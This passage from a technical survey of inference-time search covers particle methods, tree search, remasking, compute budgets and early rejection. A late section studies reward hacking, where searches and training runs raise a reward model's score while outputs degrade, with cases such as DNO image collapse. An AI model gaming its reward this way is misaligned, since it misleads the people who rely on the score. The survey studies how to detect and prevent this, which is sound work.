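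Dang and colleagues tested the method on GSM8K with the masked diffusion model LLaDA-8B and Zhang and colleagues' process reward model. With two iterations of 8 particles each, the method solved 93.25% of the problems, compared with 92.32% for SMC with 16 particles, a difference of about 12 problems out of 1,319. An adaptive version, which starts with one answer and runs iterations only while the reward is below a threshold, solved 90.07% with an average of 2.9 particles, compared with 88.55% for SMC with 4. Part of this saving in particles comes from stopping early, which the SMC baseline did not do.

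### Iterations, particles, steps and reward estimates

Dang and colleagues also compared ways to use a fixed budget of particles. In one task, the base model was MDLM, a small masked diffusion model, and the reward came from a classifier trained on CoLA, a set of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. The table shows the percentage of 300 texts that the classifier accepted. Each row divides the same total number of particles among one, two, four or eight iterations.

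| Total particles | 1 iteration | 2 iterations | 4 iterations | 8 iterations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 87.3 | 87.0 | 89.7 | 79.0 |
| 32 | 89.7 | 84.0 | 88.7 | 90.0 |
| 64 | 85.7 | 79.7 | 86.3 | 88.7 |
| 128 | 86.3 | 79.0 | 83.3 | 80.3 |
| 256 | 78.7 | 80.0 | 73.0 | 77.0 |

Each entry has a standard error of about 2 points, and no number of iterations is consistently best. More computation did not help, since the best result with 256 particles is 10 points below the best with 32. The drop may occur because a larger population contains more partial texts that score too high by chance, which the search then favours. Over-optimisation of the classifier cannot explain it, because the same classifier measures the result.

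The budget can also go toward more denoising steps instead of more particles. For example, 32 particles with 128 steps each need as many network runs as 2 particles with 2,048 steps each. More particles with fewer steps generally did better, including with best-of-N and SMC.

The quality of the reward estimates mattered more than the number of iterations. In a separate test with 50-token texts, SMC with 16 particles scored 76.2% on the CoLA task when it filled the masks with random draws from the model's probabilities, and 94.8% when it filled them with likely tokens, which makes the estimates less noisy. Best-of-16, which scores only finished texts, reached 96.9%, so guidance from the noisy estimates was worse than no guidance. Scoring several guesses per partial text also raised accuracy, but a single guess made of the most likely tokens gave the best accuracy for the computation used.

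Remasking, which hides some revealed tokens again during sampling, helped most when there were few particles. With 4 particles, using ReMDM, an earlier remasking sampler, raised SMC's score from 66.6% to 91.7%. With the same sampler and estimates, particle Gibbs scored lower than SMC with 4 particles (77.3% against 91.7%), about the same with 16, and slightly higher with 64 (99.1% against 97.5%). The particle Gibbs runs used only one iteration, so they show the disadvantage of reserving a particle for the reference but not the benefit of repeated passes.

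### Tree search with TReASURe

Sampling repeatedly from one partly masked text gives a tree search few distinct branches, because a single small denoising step changes few tokens. Yu, Li and colleagues (2025) tried this in *Tree Reward-Aligned Search for TREASURE in Masked Diffusion Language Models*, and most texts had only one or two distinct branches. Their method, TReASURe, skips to the next time the model would unmask a token. It then picks one masked position at random and creates a branch for each of the *b* most likely tokens there.

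This takes one network run. With *n* masked tokens and a step size of *h*, repeated sampling would need an average of

$$\frac{b}{1-e^{-nh}}$$

runs to produce *b* branches, even if no two were the same. For six masked tokens, five branches and a step size of 0.01, that is 86 runs.

TReASURe scores a branch by filling all the remaining masks with their most likely tokens, using the probabilities it already has. This removes the sampling noise and needs no further network run, but it can misjudge a branch. If it branches at the second token in the two-sentence example, it scores the "dog" branch as "The dog barked at the cat" and the "cat" branch as "The cat barked at the cat". The second sentence is wrong because TReASURe computed the probabilities before it placed "cat". Running the network again for each branch would give the "cat" branch its correct ending, "hissed at the dog".

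On the CoLA task, keeping two texts at each level scored 77.7%. Running the network again for every branch raised the score to 84.3%, but it also raised the number of network runs per level from 2 to 10. TReASURe scored 93.3% with 8 runs per level by keeping more texts instead.

Yu and colleagues also bound the error of this score. Suppose that changing one token changes the reward by at most *c*. The score then differs from the average reward of random guesses, which draw each masked token separately, by at most *c* times a sum over the masked positions. Each position adds one minus its highest token probability to the sum. With all six tokens masked in the example, the bound is 3 × 0.4*c*, or 1.2*c*. A small bound does not guarantee that the score is close to the value function, because the bound compares the score only with guesses that draw each token separately.

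The table shows the percentage of 128-token texts from MDLM that met each target under each method. The targets were grammatical text, positive text and toxic text. The toxic target tests how easily a search can draw harmful outputs from a model.

| Method | Network runs per text | Grammatical | Toxic | Positive |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 16,000 | 77.6 | 11.1 | 65.6 |
| SMC, 16 particles | 16,000 | 76.4 | 9.7 | 61.3 |
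| TReASURe, keeping 2 texts | about 256 | 77.7 | 64.0 | 98.7 |
| TReASURe, keeping 16 texts | about 2,000 | 98.4 | 100 | 100 |

Yu and colleagues did not count scoring in the budget. The widest search scored up to 320 branches at each of 128 levels, or about 41,000 guesses per text, while best-of-16 scored 16 texts. The same classifiers guided the search and measured its success, so the results show that TReASURe is very good at producing texts that a classifier scores highly, but not that these texts are better by any other standard.

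The paper's proof that keeping more texts never lowers the final reward assumes that the narrow and wide searches choose from the same candidates at every level. But the extra texts in a wider search produce extra branches, which can displace a text that would have finished best. Wider searches did score higher in the experiments, while trying more tokens per position with the same number of texts did not reliably help.

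### Remasking under reward guidance

MDM-VGB, the June 2026 method from *VGB for Masked Diffusion Model*, lets the VGB walk unmask or remask a token at any position. If *z* is a text with *k* of its *n* tokens revealed, the walk chooses each move with a probability proportional to its weight:

$$\text{unmask position } i \text{ as } v:\ \frac{p_i(v\mid z)\,\hat V(z^+)\,\hat V(z)^\lambda}{n-k},\qquad \text{remask position } j:\ \frac{\hat V(z)\,\hat V(z^-)^\lambda}{k}.$$

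Here $p_i(v\mid z)$ is the model's probability for token *v* at position *i*, $\hat V$ is the estimated value, and $z^+$ and $z^-$ are the texts after the move. The parameter λ controls how strongly the walk is biased toward remasking tokens whose removal raises the score. Moves into or out of a finished text omit the λ factor.

Suppose the partial text is "The cat barked at the [MASK]", and the score is 0.8 after remasking "cat" or "barked" and 0.1 after remasking any of the other three tokens. If λ is 0, a remasking move picks each of the five unmasked tokens 20% of the time. If λ is 1, it picks one of the two clashing words 84% of the time.

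Dividing by *n* − *k* and *k* balances unmasking and remasking. A six-token text has 20 patterns with three masks but only one with none, and this gap grows exponentially with length. Without the division, the walk can take exponentially long to approach the target.

As with left-to-right VGB, errors in the partial scores do not change the long-run distribution of finished texts, which is the tilted distribution if the final reward is exact. If every partial score lies between *m* and *M* and is within a factor κ of its true value, the number of steps needed is of the order of

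$$n^2\kappa^4\left(\frac{M}{m}\right)^{2\lambda},$$

ignoring logarithmic factors. The guarantee weakens as λ rises. With scores between 0.1 and 1, moving from λ = 0 to λ = 1 multiplies the bound by 100. In tests on repairing bracket strings, a moderate λ worked best.

The table gives success rates in percent, with a budget of about 16 ordinary generations per output. For Sudoku, the partial score checked only whether the grid already broke a rule, so it could not detect a grid that obeyed the rules but had no solution. A molecule counted as a success if its drug-likeness would place it in the top 5% of a reference sample from the base model.

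| Method | Sudoku | Text without "e" | Molecules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Base model | 92.9 | 0.0 | 3.2 |
| Best-of-16 | 99.3 | 0.1 | 41.0 |
| Guided unmasking, no remasking | 86.9 | 100 | 39.1 |
| MDM-VGB | 92.0 | 100 | 61.3 |
| MDM-VGB with momentum | 100 | 100 | 90.6 |

On Sudoku, plain MDM-VGB did no better than the unguided model, and it beat best-of-16 only with momentum added. For text without the letter "e", guided unmasking alone satisfied the rule, and remasking hardly changed a judge model's quality rating (5.86 against 5.72).

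Remasking is most useful for repairing finished outputs. MDM-VGB fixed 99.4% of bracket strings with errors, taking 30 moves on average. Left-to-right VGB fixed 25.6% and took 128 moves, because it has to erase everything after an early error to reach it. With momentum, the left-to-right version fixed 80.9% in 76 moves.

### The model's own confidence as the reward

All these searches need an external reward. *Self-Rewarding Sequential Monte Carlo for Masked Diffusion Language Models* (Luo, Jin and colleagues, 2026) uses the model's own confidence instead. Whenever the sampler reveals tokens in a particle, the method multiplies that particle's weight by the probabilities the model gave those tokens. It resamples when the weights become too uneven and finally returns the particle with the highest weight.

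Confidence measures the probability the model assigned to each token when the sampler revealed it. It depends on the order in which the sampler reveals tokens and on how many it reveals at once. In the two-sentence example, revealing one token at a time gives "The cat hissed at the dog" a confidence of 0.4. Revealing all the tokens at once gives it 0.064 (0.4³), less than the 0.144 for the nonsensical "The cat barked at the cat". Revealing only tokens above a probability threshold, as Luo and colleagues do with their larger models, makes such errors less likely.

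Even when the sampler reveals one token at a time, weighting by confidence mainly makes the model's most probable texts more common. The base model already draws each text in proportion to its probability, and weighting by that probability again roughly squares it, so the 60/40 split between the two sentences becomes 69/31. This helps if the most probable answer is right, but if that answer is wrong, it appears more often.

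Luo and colleagues compared methods on Dream-7B, a masked diffusion model, giving each the same amount of computation. Best-of-N also chose its output by confidence. The table gives accuracy in percent on two sets each of mathematics and programming problems.

| Problems | One answer | Best-of-N | Majority vote | Self-rewarding SMC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GSM8K | 77.3 | 77.4 | 81.9 | 78.9 |
| MATH | 42.2 | 44.6 | 37.6 | 45.4 |
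| HumanEval | 50.3 | 54.3 | 50.0 | 60.7 |
| MBPP | 43.2 | 45.8 | 47.4 | 45.2 |
| Average | 53.2 | 55.5 | 54.2 | 57.5 |

Most of the lead over best-of-N comes from HumanEval, where it is 6.4 points, or about 10 problems. Majority voting did better on GSM8K and MBPP, so the most confident answer is not always the best choice. Confidence is still somewhat informative, since with another model, LLaDA-1.5, the most confident of four finished particles was right more often than a random one on both GSM8K and HumanEval.

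Early confidence is less dependable. In 24% to 31% of text blocks, the particle that led at the end of the block had not led at the start. In one example, ordinary decoding wrote that 3 Blinkets (an invented unit) equal 7 Blinkets and based the rest of its solution on that error. Self-rewarding SMC found the correct conversion by following several particles.

For open-ended text, the method cut perplexity from 46.8 to 25.8, while best-of-N reached 38.6. Perplexity is lower when a language model, here GPT-2, assigns a text higher probability. A search that favours probable tokens therefore tends to score well, and a low score is weak evidence that the text is true or useful. With 16 particles, perplexity fell to 20.5, but token entropy, a measure of variety, also fell, from 5.33 without search to 5.00.

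## Setting the budget: what branches and scores cost

One search can use several times as much compute as another even when both draw 16 answers. For example, one may call the reward model once per answer while the other calls it after every step. Their running times may also differ, with one finishing in seconds and the other taking minutes. A compute-matched comparison gives every method the same total compute for generation and scoring, so the first step is to add up what each method uses.

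### A formula for work and waiting

The work that a search does is

$$W=g\,c_g+\ell\,c_\ell+v\,c_v+m,$$

where *g* is the number of steps it generates, ℓ the number of rollouts and *v* the number of reward calls. Each *c* is the cost of one of these, and *m* is the cost of reading stored data from memory. Waiting time needs its own formula because branches can run side by side. If the search works in *K* rounds and cannot start a round before the last one is over, the wait is

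$$L=\sum_{k=1}^{K}\left(\max_i t_{k,i}+s_k\right),$$

where $t_{k,i}$ is the time that branch *i* takes in round *k* and $s_k$ is the time for scoring that round.

*When To Solve, When To Verify* (Singhi, Bansal and colleagues, 2025) uses the common estimate that a language model with *P* parameters performs 2*P* arithmetic operations per token. Reading a token takes about as many operations as writing one, but reading is much faster because the model can process a whole text in one pass, while it has to write one token at a time.

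### One problem under three searches

Suppose a solution has ten steps of 100 tokens, and the generator and the reward model each have 7 billion parameters. One unit of work is then the processing of one step by either model, about 1.4 trillion operations. The example ignores the prompt and memory, and no solution ends early. Each search draws its candidates as follows:

- Best-of-16 writes 16 solutions and scores each once.
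- Beam search starts with 16 first steps, keeps the best four, and gives each of them four children at every later step. It scores every child.
- Monte Carlo tree search adds four children at a time and rolls each out once to a finished solution, which it scores. It does this 40 times, four times at each depth.

| Search | Steps written | Reward calls | Total work | Total if the scorer rereads | Steps in sequence |
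|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Best-of-16 | 160 | 16 | 320 | 320 | 10 |
| Beam search | 160 | 160 | 320 | 1,040 | 10 |
| Tree search | 880 | 160 | 1,760 | 2,480 | 220 |

The fourth column assumes that the reward model caches its work on earlier steps and processes only the new ones. Beam search then uses as much compute as best-of-16. If the reward model instead reprocesses all the earlier steps at every call, beam search uses more than three times as much compute as best-of-16, although both generate 160 steps. Tree search uses a lot of compute because a child at the first step needs nine more steps before it can be scored. *Can 1B LLM Surpass 405B LLM?* (2025) excludes Monte Carlo tree search from its comparisons because of this kind of inefficiency.

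The sizes of the two models matter as much as the number of calls. If a 1-billion-parameter generator is paired with a 7-billion-parameter scorer, scoring uses seven-eighths of the compute even in best-of-16. A budget stated in samples or generated tokens leaves out both the model sizes and the scoring compute.

A judge that writes out its reasoning adds still more overhead, mostly in time. *Parallel Test-Time Scaling with Multi-Sequence Verifiers* (Kim, Jang and colleagues, 2026) reports that a language model took about 130 seconds to choose among 16 candidates, while the paper's small verifier took 0.006 seconds. A search can use the language model once at the end, but it would be too slow to run after every step.

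### Memory

While a language model writes, it stores data about every earlier token in what engineers call the key-value cache, and it reads the whole cache back for each new token. Sadhukhan, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Kinetics*, add this reading to the cost. Without the prompt, their formula for *N* outputs of *L* tokens is

$$2PNL+(r+I)\,D\,N L^2.$$

*D* is the size of the cache per token, and *r* is a constant set by the model's design. *I* is the number of operations the chip could do in the time it takes to read one unit of data, so it converts memory reads into operations. The first term depends only on the total number of tokens, but the second grows with the square of the length of each output. The second term is therefore ten times as large for one output of 20,000 tokens as for ten outputs of 2,000 tokens.

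The cache also takes up memory. Qwen3-0.6B occupies 1.2 gigabytes, but its cache for 32,000 tokens takes 3.5, so 16 outputs of that length would need 56 gigabytes of cache. Qwen3-32B needs only 8 gigabytes of cache per output of the same length. Small models therefore save less memory than their parameter counts suggest. In tests with the Qwen3 family, Sadhukhan and colleagues found it better to move to a larger model, up to about 14 billion parameters, before drawing more samples. They measured coverage, which assumes a perfect verifier, so the threshold could differ when the verifier is faulty.

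Branches that begin with the same text can share the cache for that text. *A Survey on Test-Time Scaling in Large Language Models* (2025) describes a tree search designed to share more of the cache, which reduced its size by up to 1.8 times and ran 1.4 times faster than an earlier method. Moving branches out of the GPU's memory is a poor alternative if the search will return to them soon, because the link to the rest of the computer is 125 times slower than a B200 GPU's memory, according to *The KV Cache Is the New Memory Wall* (2026).

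### Parallel and serial spending

Suppose an average step in the example takes 2 seconds, the slowest of 16 takes 3, and scoring a round takes 0.1. Beam search waits for the slowest branch in each of ten rounds, so it takes 31 seconds. Best-of-16 waits only once, at the end. If step times vary independently, each solution's slow and fast steps partly cancel out by then, and the search finishes in about 23 seconds. The tree search needs the result of one expansion before it can choose the next, so it takes more than seven minutes.

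*Taming Speculative Search for Test-Time Scaling in LLM Serving* reports that waiting for slower branches took a median of 20% to 55% of beam search's running time, and more on harder problems. A server can let fast branches continue before the others have scores, but it then generates steps that the search will discard and makes two to three times as many scoring calls. With more than eight requests at once, the simple version of this method was slower than waiting.

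Parallel work also needs more time or more hardware once the existing hardware is full. In *Fast Best-of-N Decoding via Speculative Rejection* (Sun, Haider and colleagues, 2024), one GPU could fit 120 answers at once, so best-of-480 needed either four GPUs or four times as long.

The method that uses fewer tokens is sometimes slower. *Faster and Better LLMs via Latency-Aware Test-Time Scaling* (Wang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) compared one long chain of reasoning with a majority vote over several shorter ones. The long chain used fewer tokens, but the vote reached the same accuracy up to 1.6 times faster.

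Huang, Damani and colleagues (2025), in *Latency and Token-Aware Test-Time Compute*, therefore give each cost its own price. They choose the method with the highest value of

$$a-\lambda_T T-\lambda_L L,$$

where *a* is the probability of a correct answer, *T* the number of tokens and *L* the waiting time. If beam search raised *a* from 0.60 to 0.65 in the example and took 8 seconds longer, it would be worth choosing only for someone who values a second at less than 0.6 percentage points of accuracy.

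### An image model

For images, decoding can take more compute than denoising. Suppose an image takes 50 denoising steps of one unit each, and each reward call takes three units, two to decode the image and one to score it. Each step also produces the denoised estimate at no extra compute. Best-of-4 then takes 4 × 50 + 4 × 3 = 212 units. Steering four images and scoring them after every step takes 200 + 200 × 3 = 800, with the same amount of denoising. Scoring after every tenth step reduces the total to 260. If the compressed image could be scored without decoding, as in LatSearch, scoring after every step would take 400. The actual figures depend on the model, so it helps to time one denoising step and one reward call before comparing methods.

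### Drawing or checking

Once checks have a price, a fixed budget can buy many answers with few checks or few answers with many. Singhi and colleagues studied this choice with verifiers that write out their reasoning. If each of *S* solutions gets *V* checks, and a check is λ times as long as a solution, the cost in solutions is

$$C=S(1+\lambda V).$$

Their fine-tuned verifier used checks twice as long as solutions. With 32 checks, each solution cost as much as 65 unchecked ones.

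Including the compute spent on checking, the verifier needed 8 times the compute of majority voting to match it on MATH problems with Llama-3.1-8B, even though it needed only a quarter as many solutions. It needed 128 times the compute to improve on voting's best result by 3.8%. The pattern was the same with other models. The gains are also hard to measure. On GPQA, Llama-3.3-70B used 256 times the compute to gain 2.5% on a sample of 64 questions, a difference of fewer than two questions. Checking helped most on hard problems, where the most common answer is often wrong.

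Singhi and colleagues then looked for the best split between solutions and checks at each compute budget $C$ and fitted power laws to the results. For Llama-3.1-8B, the best number of solutions grew as $C^{0.57}$ and the best number of checks as $C^{0.39}$.

| Generator | Exponent for solutions | Exponent for checks | Growth in solutions and checks when the budget grows 16-fold |
|---|---|---|---|
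| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.57 | 0.39 | 4.9×, 2.9× |
| Qwen-2.5-7B | 0.75 | 0.32 | 8.0×, 2.4× |
| Llama-3.3-70B | 0.69 | 0.43 | 6.8×, 3.3× |

In all three cases, solutions should grow faster than checks, but the exponents differ too much to carry over from one model to another. The exponents in the last two rows also cannot hold at every budget, because they add up to more than 1. When checks use nearly all the compute, *C* is proportional to *S* times *V*, so following those exponents would eventually exceed the budget.

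A rule like this also doesn't account for whether repeated checks help. In Iyengar's results with language-model judges, discussed earlier, making nine calls instead of one barely helped on MATH-500 but helped a good deal on GPQA.

### Planning from a pilot

Iyengar proposes to measure such differences and plan from them. The planner, called SPLIT, takes a labelled pilot, the number of budget units that a sample and a verifier call each use, and a budget per problem. It then goes through a list of possible plans, each of which specifies one model or a mixture of two, and either a number of verifier calls per answer (1, 3, 5 or 9) or an acceptance threshold. The budget determines the number of samples. If a sample and a call each use one unit, a budget of 64 units allows 32 samples with one call per answer, or 6 samples with nine calls per answer.

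SPLIT predicts each plan's success rate by applying the success formula to the range of difficulties and verifier errors seen in the pilot, then picks the plan with the highest predicted rate. It also accounts for models that fail on the same problems. Llama-3-8B and Gemma-7B tend to fail together, so mixing them on MATH raised coverage by only 1.6 percentage points. SPLIT predicted a gain of 2.4 points, while a calculation that treated their failures as independent predicted 5.

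Iyengar planned on half of the problems in each set and tested the plans on the other half. The table shows how many percentage points each rule lost compared with the best plan in hindsight. The first two columns show results with a simulated verifier, and the last two show results with real judges.

| Rule | MATH | CodeContests | MATH-500 | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SPLIT | 0.54 | 0.82 | 0.06 | 0.02 |
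| Singhi and colleagues' exponents | 11.95 | 0.78 | 0.05 | 1.20 |
| Always the strongest model | 12.35 | 0.99 | – | – |
| Always one judge call | – | – | 0.10 | 2.58 |
| Always nine judge calls | – | – | 1.69 | 3.84 |

Across all settings, SPLIT fell 0.02 to 0.8 points short of the best plan, while every fixed rule lost at least 2.5 points in at least one setting. The two largest losses are partly artificial because, at the smallest budgets, a single sample from the 70-billion-parameter model exceeded the whole budget, so those rules returned nothing, which no sensible user would accept. The second row is also Iyengar's adaptation of a rule that Singhi and colleagues fitted for one generator and one kind of verifier.

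SPLIT has several versions. On SWE-Bench Verified, where the planner had to set the verifier's acceptance threshold, the version that let error rates vary between issues lost 0.33 points, while the version that used a single average error rate lost 2.36. Choosing between them automatically lost 0.56. The better version used no verifier for one attempt, a lenient threshold for two, and a stricter one for four or more.

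A planner can choose a good plan even when its forecasts are inaccurate, because an error that affects every plan equally does not change their order. On MATH, SPLIT's largest forecast error across plans averaged 11 points, yet its choices lost only half a point. A simple power law forecasts better in the two cases mentioned earlier. For coverage at up to 8,192 samples, its average error was 2.6 points, compared with 3.3 for SPLIT. For top-score selection on SWE-Bench Verified, it was 1.6 points, compared with 3.3 for SPLIT.

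The budgets leave out the pilot, which takes 2,048 labelled answers per model (32 samples for each of 64 MATH problems). This is worthwhile only if the plan will be used for many later problems. SPLIT also adds up time as if samples ran one after another, so a user who cares about waiting time has to account for parallel runs separately.

### Stopping early

A plan can also use early search results to decide how much more work to do. The simplest way to save work is to stop at the first accepted answer, which cut the work by 5% to 25% in Iyengar's simulations on CodeContests. Redirecting the saved work to problems that were still unsolved raised success by 0.56 points, which roughly matched the best fixed plan chosen in hindsight.

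Huang, Damani and colleagues set the budget before generation starts. A small network predicts from the question how likely each method is to solve it, which avoids the thousands of trial solutions that Snell and colleagues used to estimate difficulty. The system often chose beam search when the penalties on tokens and time were low, and moved to less compute-intensive methods and fewer samples when they were higher. On a set of mathematics problems, it balanced accuracy against tokens and time better than any fixed method.

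*UNISCALE* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) chooses the model as well as the search settings, and keeps learning while the system is in use. Its learning signal includes whether each answer was correct, which is often unknown in deployment.

Other methods abandon weak candidates midway. Speculative rejection, introduced by Sun and colleagues in 2024, starts more answers at once than the GPU has memory to finish. When memory is nearly full, a reward model scores the unfinished answers, and the program stops a fixed share of them, such as the lowest-scoring half. The rest continue until memory is nearly full again.

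With Llama-3-8B, speculative rejection on one GPU reached a reward that best-of-N would have needed 16 to 32 GPUs to match. Part of this advantage may come from the software, since best-of-N ran on a standard library and speculative rejection ran on a purpose-built system. When GPT-4-Turbo, which had not guided the search, judged the answers, speculative rejection beat best-of-120 in 66% of comparisons on average. Best-of-3,840 beat best-of-120 in 63%, though it did better than speculative rejection with one of the three models. The gain was smaller for a model that wrote short answers, because there were fewer chances to reject any of them.

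In *Accelerating LLM Reasoning via Early Rejection with Partial Reward Modeling*, Cheshmi, Khan and colleagues (2025) apply the idea within beam search. They score each step after its first 32 to 128 tokens and finish only the highest-scoring steps. This reduced the number of operations by a factor of 1.4 to 9, with no loss of accuracy on three sets of mathematics problems.

*UNISCALE* has a more cautious rule. It ranks solutions by their average step score and drops one only if perfect scores on all remaining steps could not raise its average above that of the best finished solution. Suppose the best finished solution averages 0.90 and the limit is ten steps. An unfinished solution that averages 0.80 after six steps can reach at most 0.88, so the program drops it. If it averaged 0.80 after only four steps, it could still reach 0.92, so the program would continue it. BetaPRM's stopping rule,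 described earlier, is less cautious because it uses a likely range for each score instead of the best possible score. Progressive seed pruning and LatSearch similarly drop candidates early when generating images and video.

### When an early score is wrong

The usual evidence for early rejection is that partial scores predict final ones. In a simple model from Cheshmi and colleagues, where a score is the sum of independent contributions from each token, the correlation after τ of *L* tokens is $\sqrt{\tau/L}$, so a correlation of 0.8 requires 64% of the text. With their reward models, the correlation rose faster than this, reaching 0.78 after 32 tokens and over 0.9 after 64. But both scores come from the same reward model. If it overrates a confident tone, it will do so in both scores, and the correlation will be high whether or not the answer is right.

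Their guarantee has the same limit, since it concerns the candidate with the highest final score. The chance of dropping it is at most

$$(N-1)\exp\left(-\frac{\Delta^2}{4\sigma^2}\right),$$

where Δ is its average lead in partial score and σ measures the noise. With 16 candidates, a lead of five times the noise gives 3%, but a lead of four gives 27%, and a lead of two gives a number above 1, which guarantees nothing.

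A better test is whether the solutions that are kept are correct more often. *Cut Your Losses! Learning to Prune Paths Early for Efficient Parallel Reasoning* (2026) starts 64 solutions, keeps 8 after 2,048 tokens and compares their average accuracy with that of all 64. Dropping solutions at random would leave the average unchanged, so a useful signal has to raise it. Signals learned from training data did better than untrained ones. *Hidden States as Early Signals* (2026) describes two ways untrained signals fail. A model can be confident and wrong, and two solutions with similar wording can reason differently, so removing one as a duplicate may remove the correct one.

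Even a higher average may not be enough. Suppose the program starts 16 ten-step solutions, each with a 10% chance of being correct, and keeps four after the third step. It writes 16 × 3 + 4 × 7 = 76 steps, the equivalent of 7.6 full solutions, instead of 160. The table shows the chance that at least one correct solution remains.

| Method | Steps written | Chance of a correct solution |
|---|---|---|
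| Finish all 16 | 160 | 81% |
| Finish 7.6 on average, with no early cut | 76 | 55% |
| Cut to 4, survivors correct 30% of the time | 76 | 76% |
| Cut to 4, survivors correct 10% of the time | 76 | 34% |
| Cut to 4, survivors correct 5% of the time | 76 | 19% |

The early score has to raise the share of correct solutions among the survivors from 10% to 18% just to match starting fewer solutions. If it raises the share by less, using it is worse than starting fewer, even if the score is better than chance.

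Stopping the whole search on one high score has a different risk, because every answer scored is another chance to stop on a wrong one. Kim and colleagues run several solutions in parallel, get a provisional answer from each whenever the model writes "Wait", and stop as soon as one answer's predicted chance of being correct passes a threshold. With their verifier, this matched the accuracy of other verifiers in less than half the time. But if 16 solutions give ten wrong provisional answers each, and each one has a 1% chance of passing by mistake, the search stops on a wrong answer 80% of the time, assuming errors are independent and no correct answer passes first.

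Sun and colleagues expect the link between partial and final scores to vary from prompt to prompt, so no single cutoff will suit them all. A pilot can show how risky a cutoff is. If the user lets every pilot solution finish and records its partial scores, they can use the same data to test any cutoff at any step without generating more solutions.

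## Checking that a higher reward means a better output

A search can raise its reward without making its outputs any better, and the reward alone gives no sign of this. Five checks can expose the problem. It makes sense to run them in this order, because a clear failure early on saves the work of the rest:

1. Judge the chosen outputs by a measure that the search did not use, such as a longer test suite or a different kind of reward model.
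2. Plot that measure against compute, beside the reward. If the reward keeps rising while the other curve falls, the search has gone too far.
3. Compare the method with best-of-N at the same total cost of generation and scoring.
4. Measure how varied the outputs are and how far they have drifted from the base model's.
5. Ask people to compare a random sample of outputs with outputs made without search, without telling them which is which.

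The first check needs labels for outputs that the search returned. *No Free Checker* (2026), a survey of verifiers for robots, explains that once a system optimises against a verifier, the verifier overestimates the gain. An error margin measured on ordinary outputs holds only for outputs from the same pool, but a search picks unusual ones.

*Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (2026) applies the second check to training by plotting the training verifier's reward beside the scores of a separate panel of judges. With a weak verifier, performance peaked at 0.293 at step 200 and then declined, while with a strong one it was still rising at the last measurement, at 0.316. The study also measured how often the panel disagreed with the verifier on grading criteria that the verifier had newly begun to accept. For a search, a user can check whether the new output is better on the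 problems where doubling N changed the choice.

A flat reward curve can also be a sign that the reward is unreliable. In *Flash-BoN* (2026), a search guided by ImageReward raised its score from 0.33 to about 1.22 with the first batch of images, then gained almost nothing in the rest of its 300 seconds. The paper suggests that ImageReward gives nearly identical scores to images in one narrow style, so it has little basis for choosing among further candidates. The selected images tended towards that style whatever the prompt.

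### A rising score and a collapsing image

Direct noise optimisation (DNO), a method from 2024, uses the reward's gradient to adjust the random noise behind an image. Ye, Duan and colleagues (2026) ran it on SDXL in *Spectral Evolution Search*, with PickScore, a model of human preferences, as the reward. Over 30 steps, the average score of four example images rose from 22.7 to 26.0, while unnatural patterns spread through their textures until the images collapsed. On the study's main prompt set, best-of-200 averaged only 23.8, so a score far above what best-of-N can reach is a reason to look at the images.

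Ye and colleagues attribute the collapse to high frequencies, meaning variation between neighbouring pixels. Fine patterns that people barely notice can strongly affect a reward model's score, so the quickest way to raise it is to add such patterns instead of changing what the image shows. DNO penalises noise that no longer resembles ordinary random noise, but this penalty did not prevent the collapse.

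Spectral Evolution Search (SES) splits the starting noise into coarse and fine parts and searches only the coarse part, keeping the fine part fixed. At the default setting, this leaves 1/256 as many numbers to search. SES draws a batch of candidates from a normal distribution, generates and scores an image from each, and refits the distribution to the best candidates. It repeats these steps without using gradients.

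The table compares the methods on SDXL. Each search could score up to 200 finished images, and each row is a separate experiment with that row's reward as the target.

| Reward | One image | Best-of-200 | SES |
|---|---|---|---|
| CLIP score | 32.07 | 43.30 | 43.53 |
| PickScore | 21.16 | 23.77 | 23.97 |
| HPS | 27.34 | 30.86 | 31.45 |
| ImageReward | −0.14 | 1.54 | 1.62 |
| Aesthetic Score | 5.22 | 6.35 | 6.55 |

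SES came first throughout, but best-of-200 achieved between 85% and 98% of SES's gain. When the budget rose to 1,000 images, SES kept raising the Aesthetic Score while best-of-N levelled off. The rise does not show that the images kept improving, because the Aesthetic Score was also the reward.

Ye and colleagues ran a better test by scoring each experiment's images on the four rewards that had not guided the search. If SES had merely exploited the target reward, these other scores should have dropped, but SES generally beat the other methods on them too. Its images were also more varied than those from particle methods at a similar Aesthetic Score. However, the main comparisons leave out DNO, so they don't directly test whether freezing the fine part prevents the collapse.

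### Drift from the base model

In *MIRA*, Zhai, Singh and colleagues (2025) attribute reward hacking to optimisation drifting towards images that the base model would hardly ever make. Developers train reward models on ordinary images, so the scores become unreliable on these unusual ones. For example, when asked for a fly, DNO produced an image that had a high Aesthetic Score but did not contain a fly.

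DNO limits changes to the noise, but Zhai and colleagues argue that a small change in noise can produce a very different image. Their proof uses a simple linear model in which the KL divergence between two output distributions equals a constant times the squared distance between their starting noises. The constant depends on the model and can be arbitrarily large. The proof therefore shows that no single noise limit is safe for every model, although a small enough limit still keeps drift low in any one model.

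MIRA penalises drift in the output instead. If $z_0$ is the original noise and $z$ the adjusted noise, it minimises

$$-r(x_0)+\beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(p(x_0\mid z)\,\|\,p(x_0\mid z_0)\big).$$

The divergence is impractical to compute for images, so the program replaces it with the average of

$$\sum_t\sigma_t^2\left(\|s(x_t\mid z_0)\|^2-\|s(x_t\mid z)\|^2\right),$$

where $s$ is the gradient that the diffusion network supplies at each step and $\sigma_t^2$ is the noise variance. Unlike a true divergence, this sum can be negative, and Zhai and colleagues leave the question of how closely it tracks the divergence to future work. It is safer to regard it as a heuristic.

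The table shows results for Stable Diffusion v1.5 on 45 animal prompts, with the Aesthetic Score as the reward. CLIPScore measures how well an image matches its prompt. The win rate is the share of comparisons in which GPT-4o preferred the image to one made without search.

| Method | Aesthetic Score | CLIPScore | Win rate | Minutes per image |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No search | 5.37 | – | – | 0.04 |
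| Best-of-50 | 6.11 | 24.07 | 56% | 1.6 |
| DNO | 9.04 | 22.96 | 42% | 5 |
| MIRA | 5.65 | 25.96 | 60% | 5 |

DNO had by far the highest reward, but it had the worst match to the prompts and a win rate below 50%. MIRA did best on both independent measures, but it raised the reward less than half as much as best-of-50 and took three times as long. With 45 prompts, the win rates have standard errors of about 7 percentage points.

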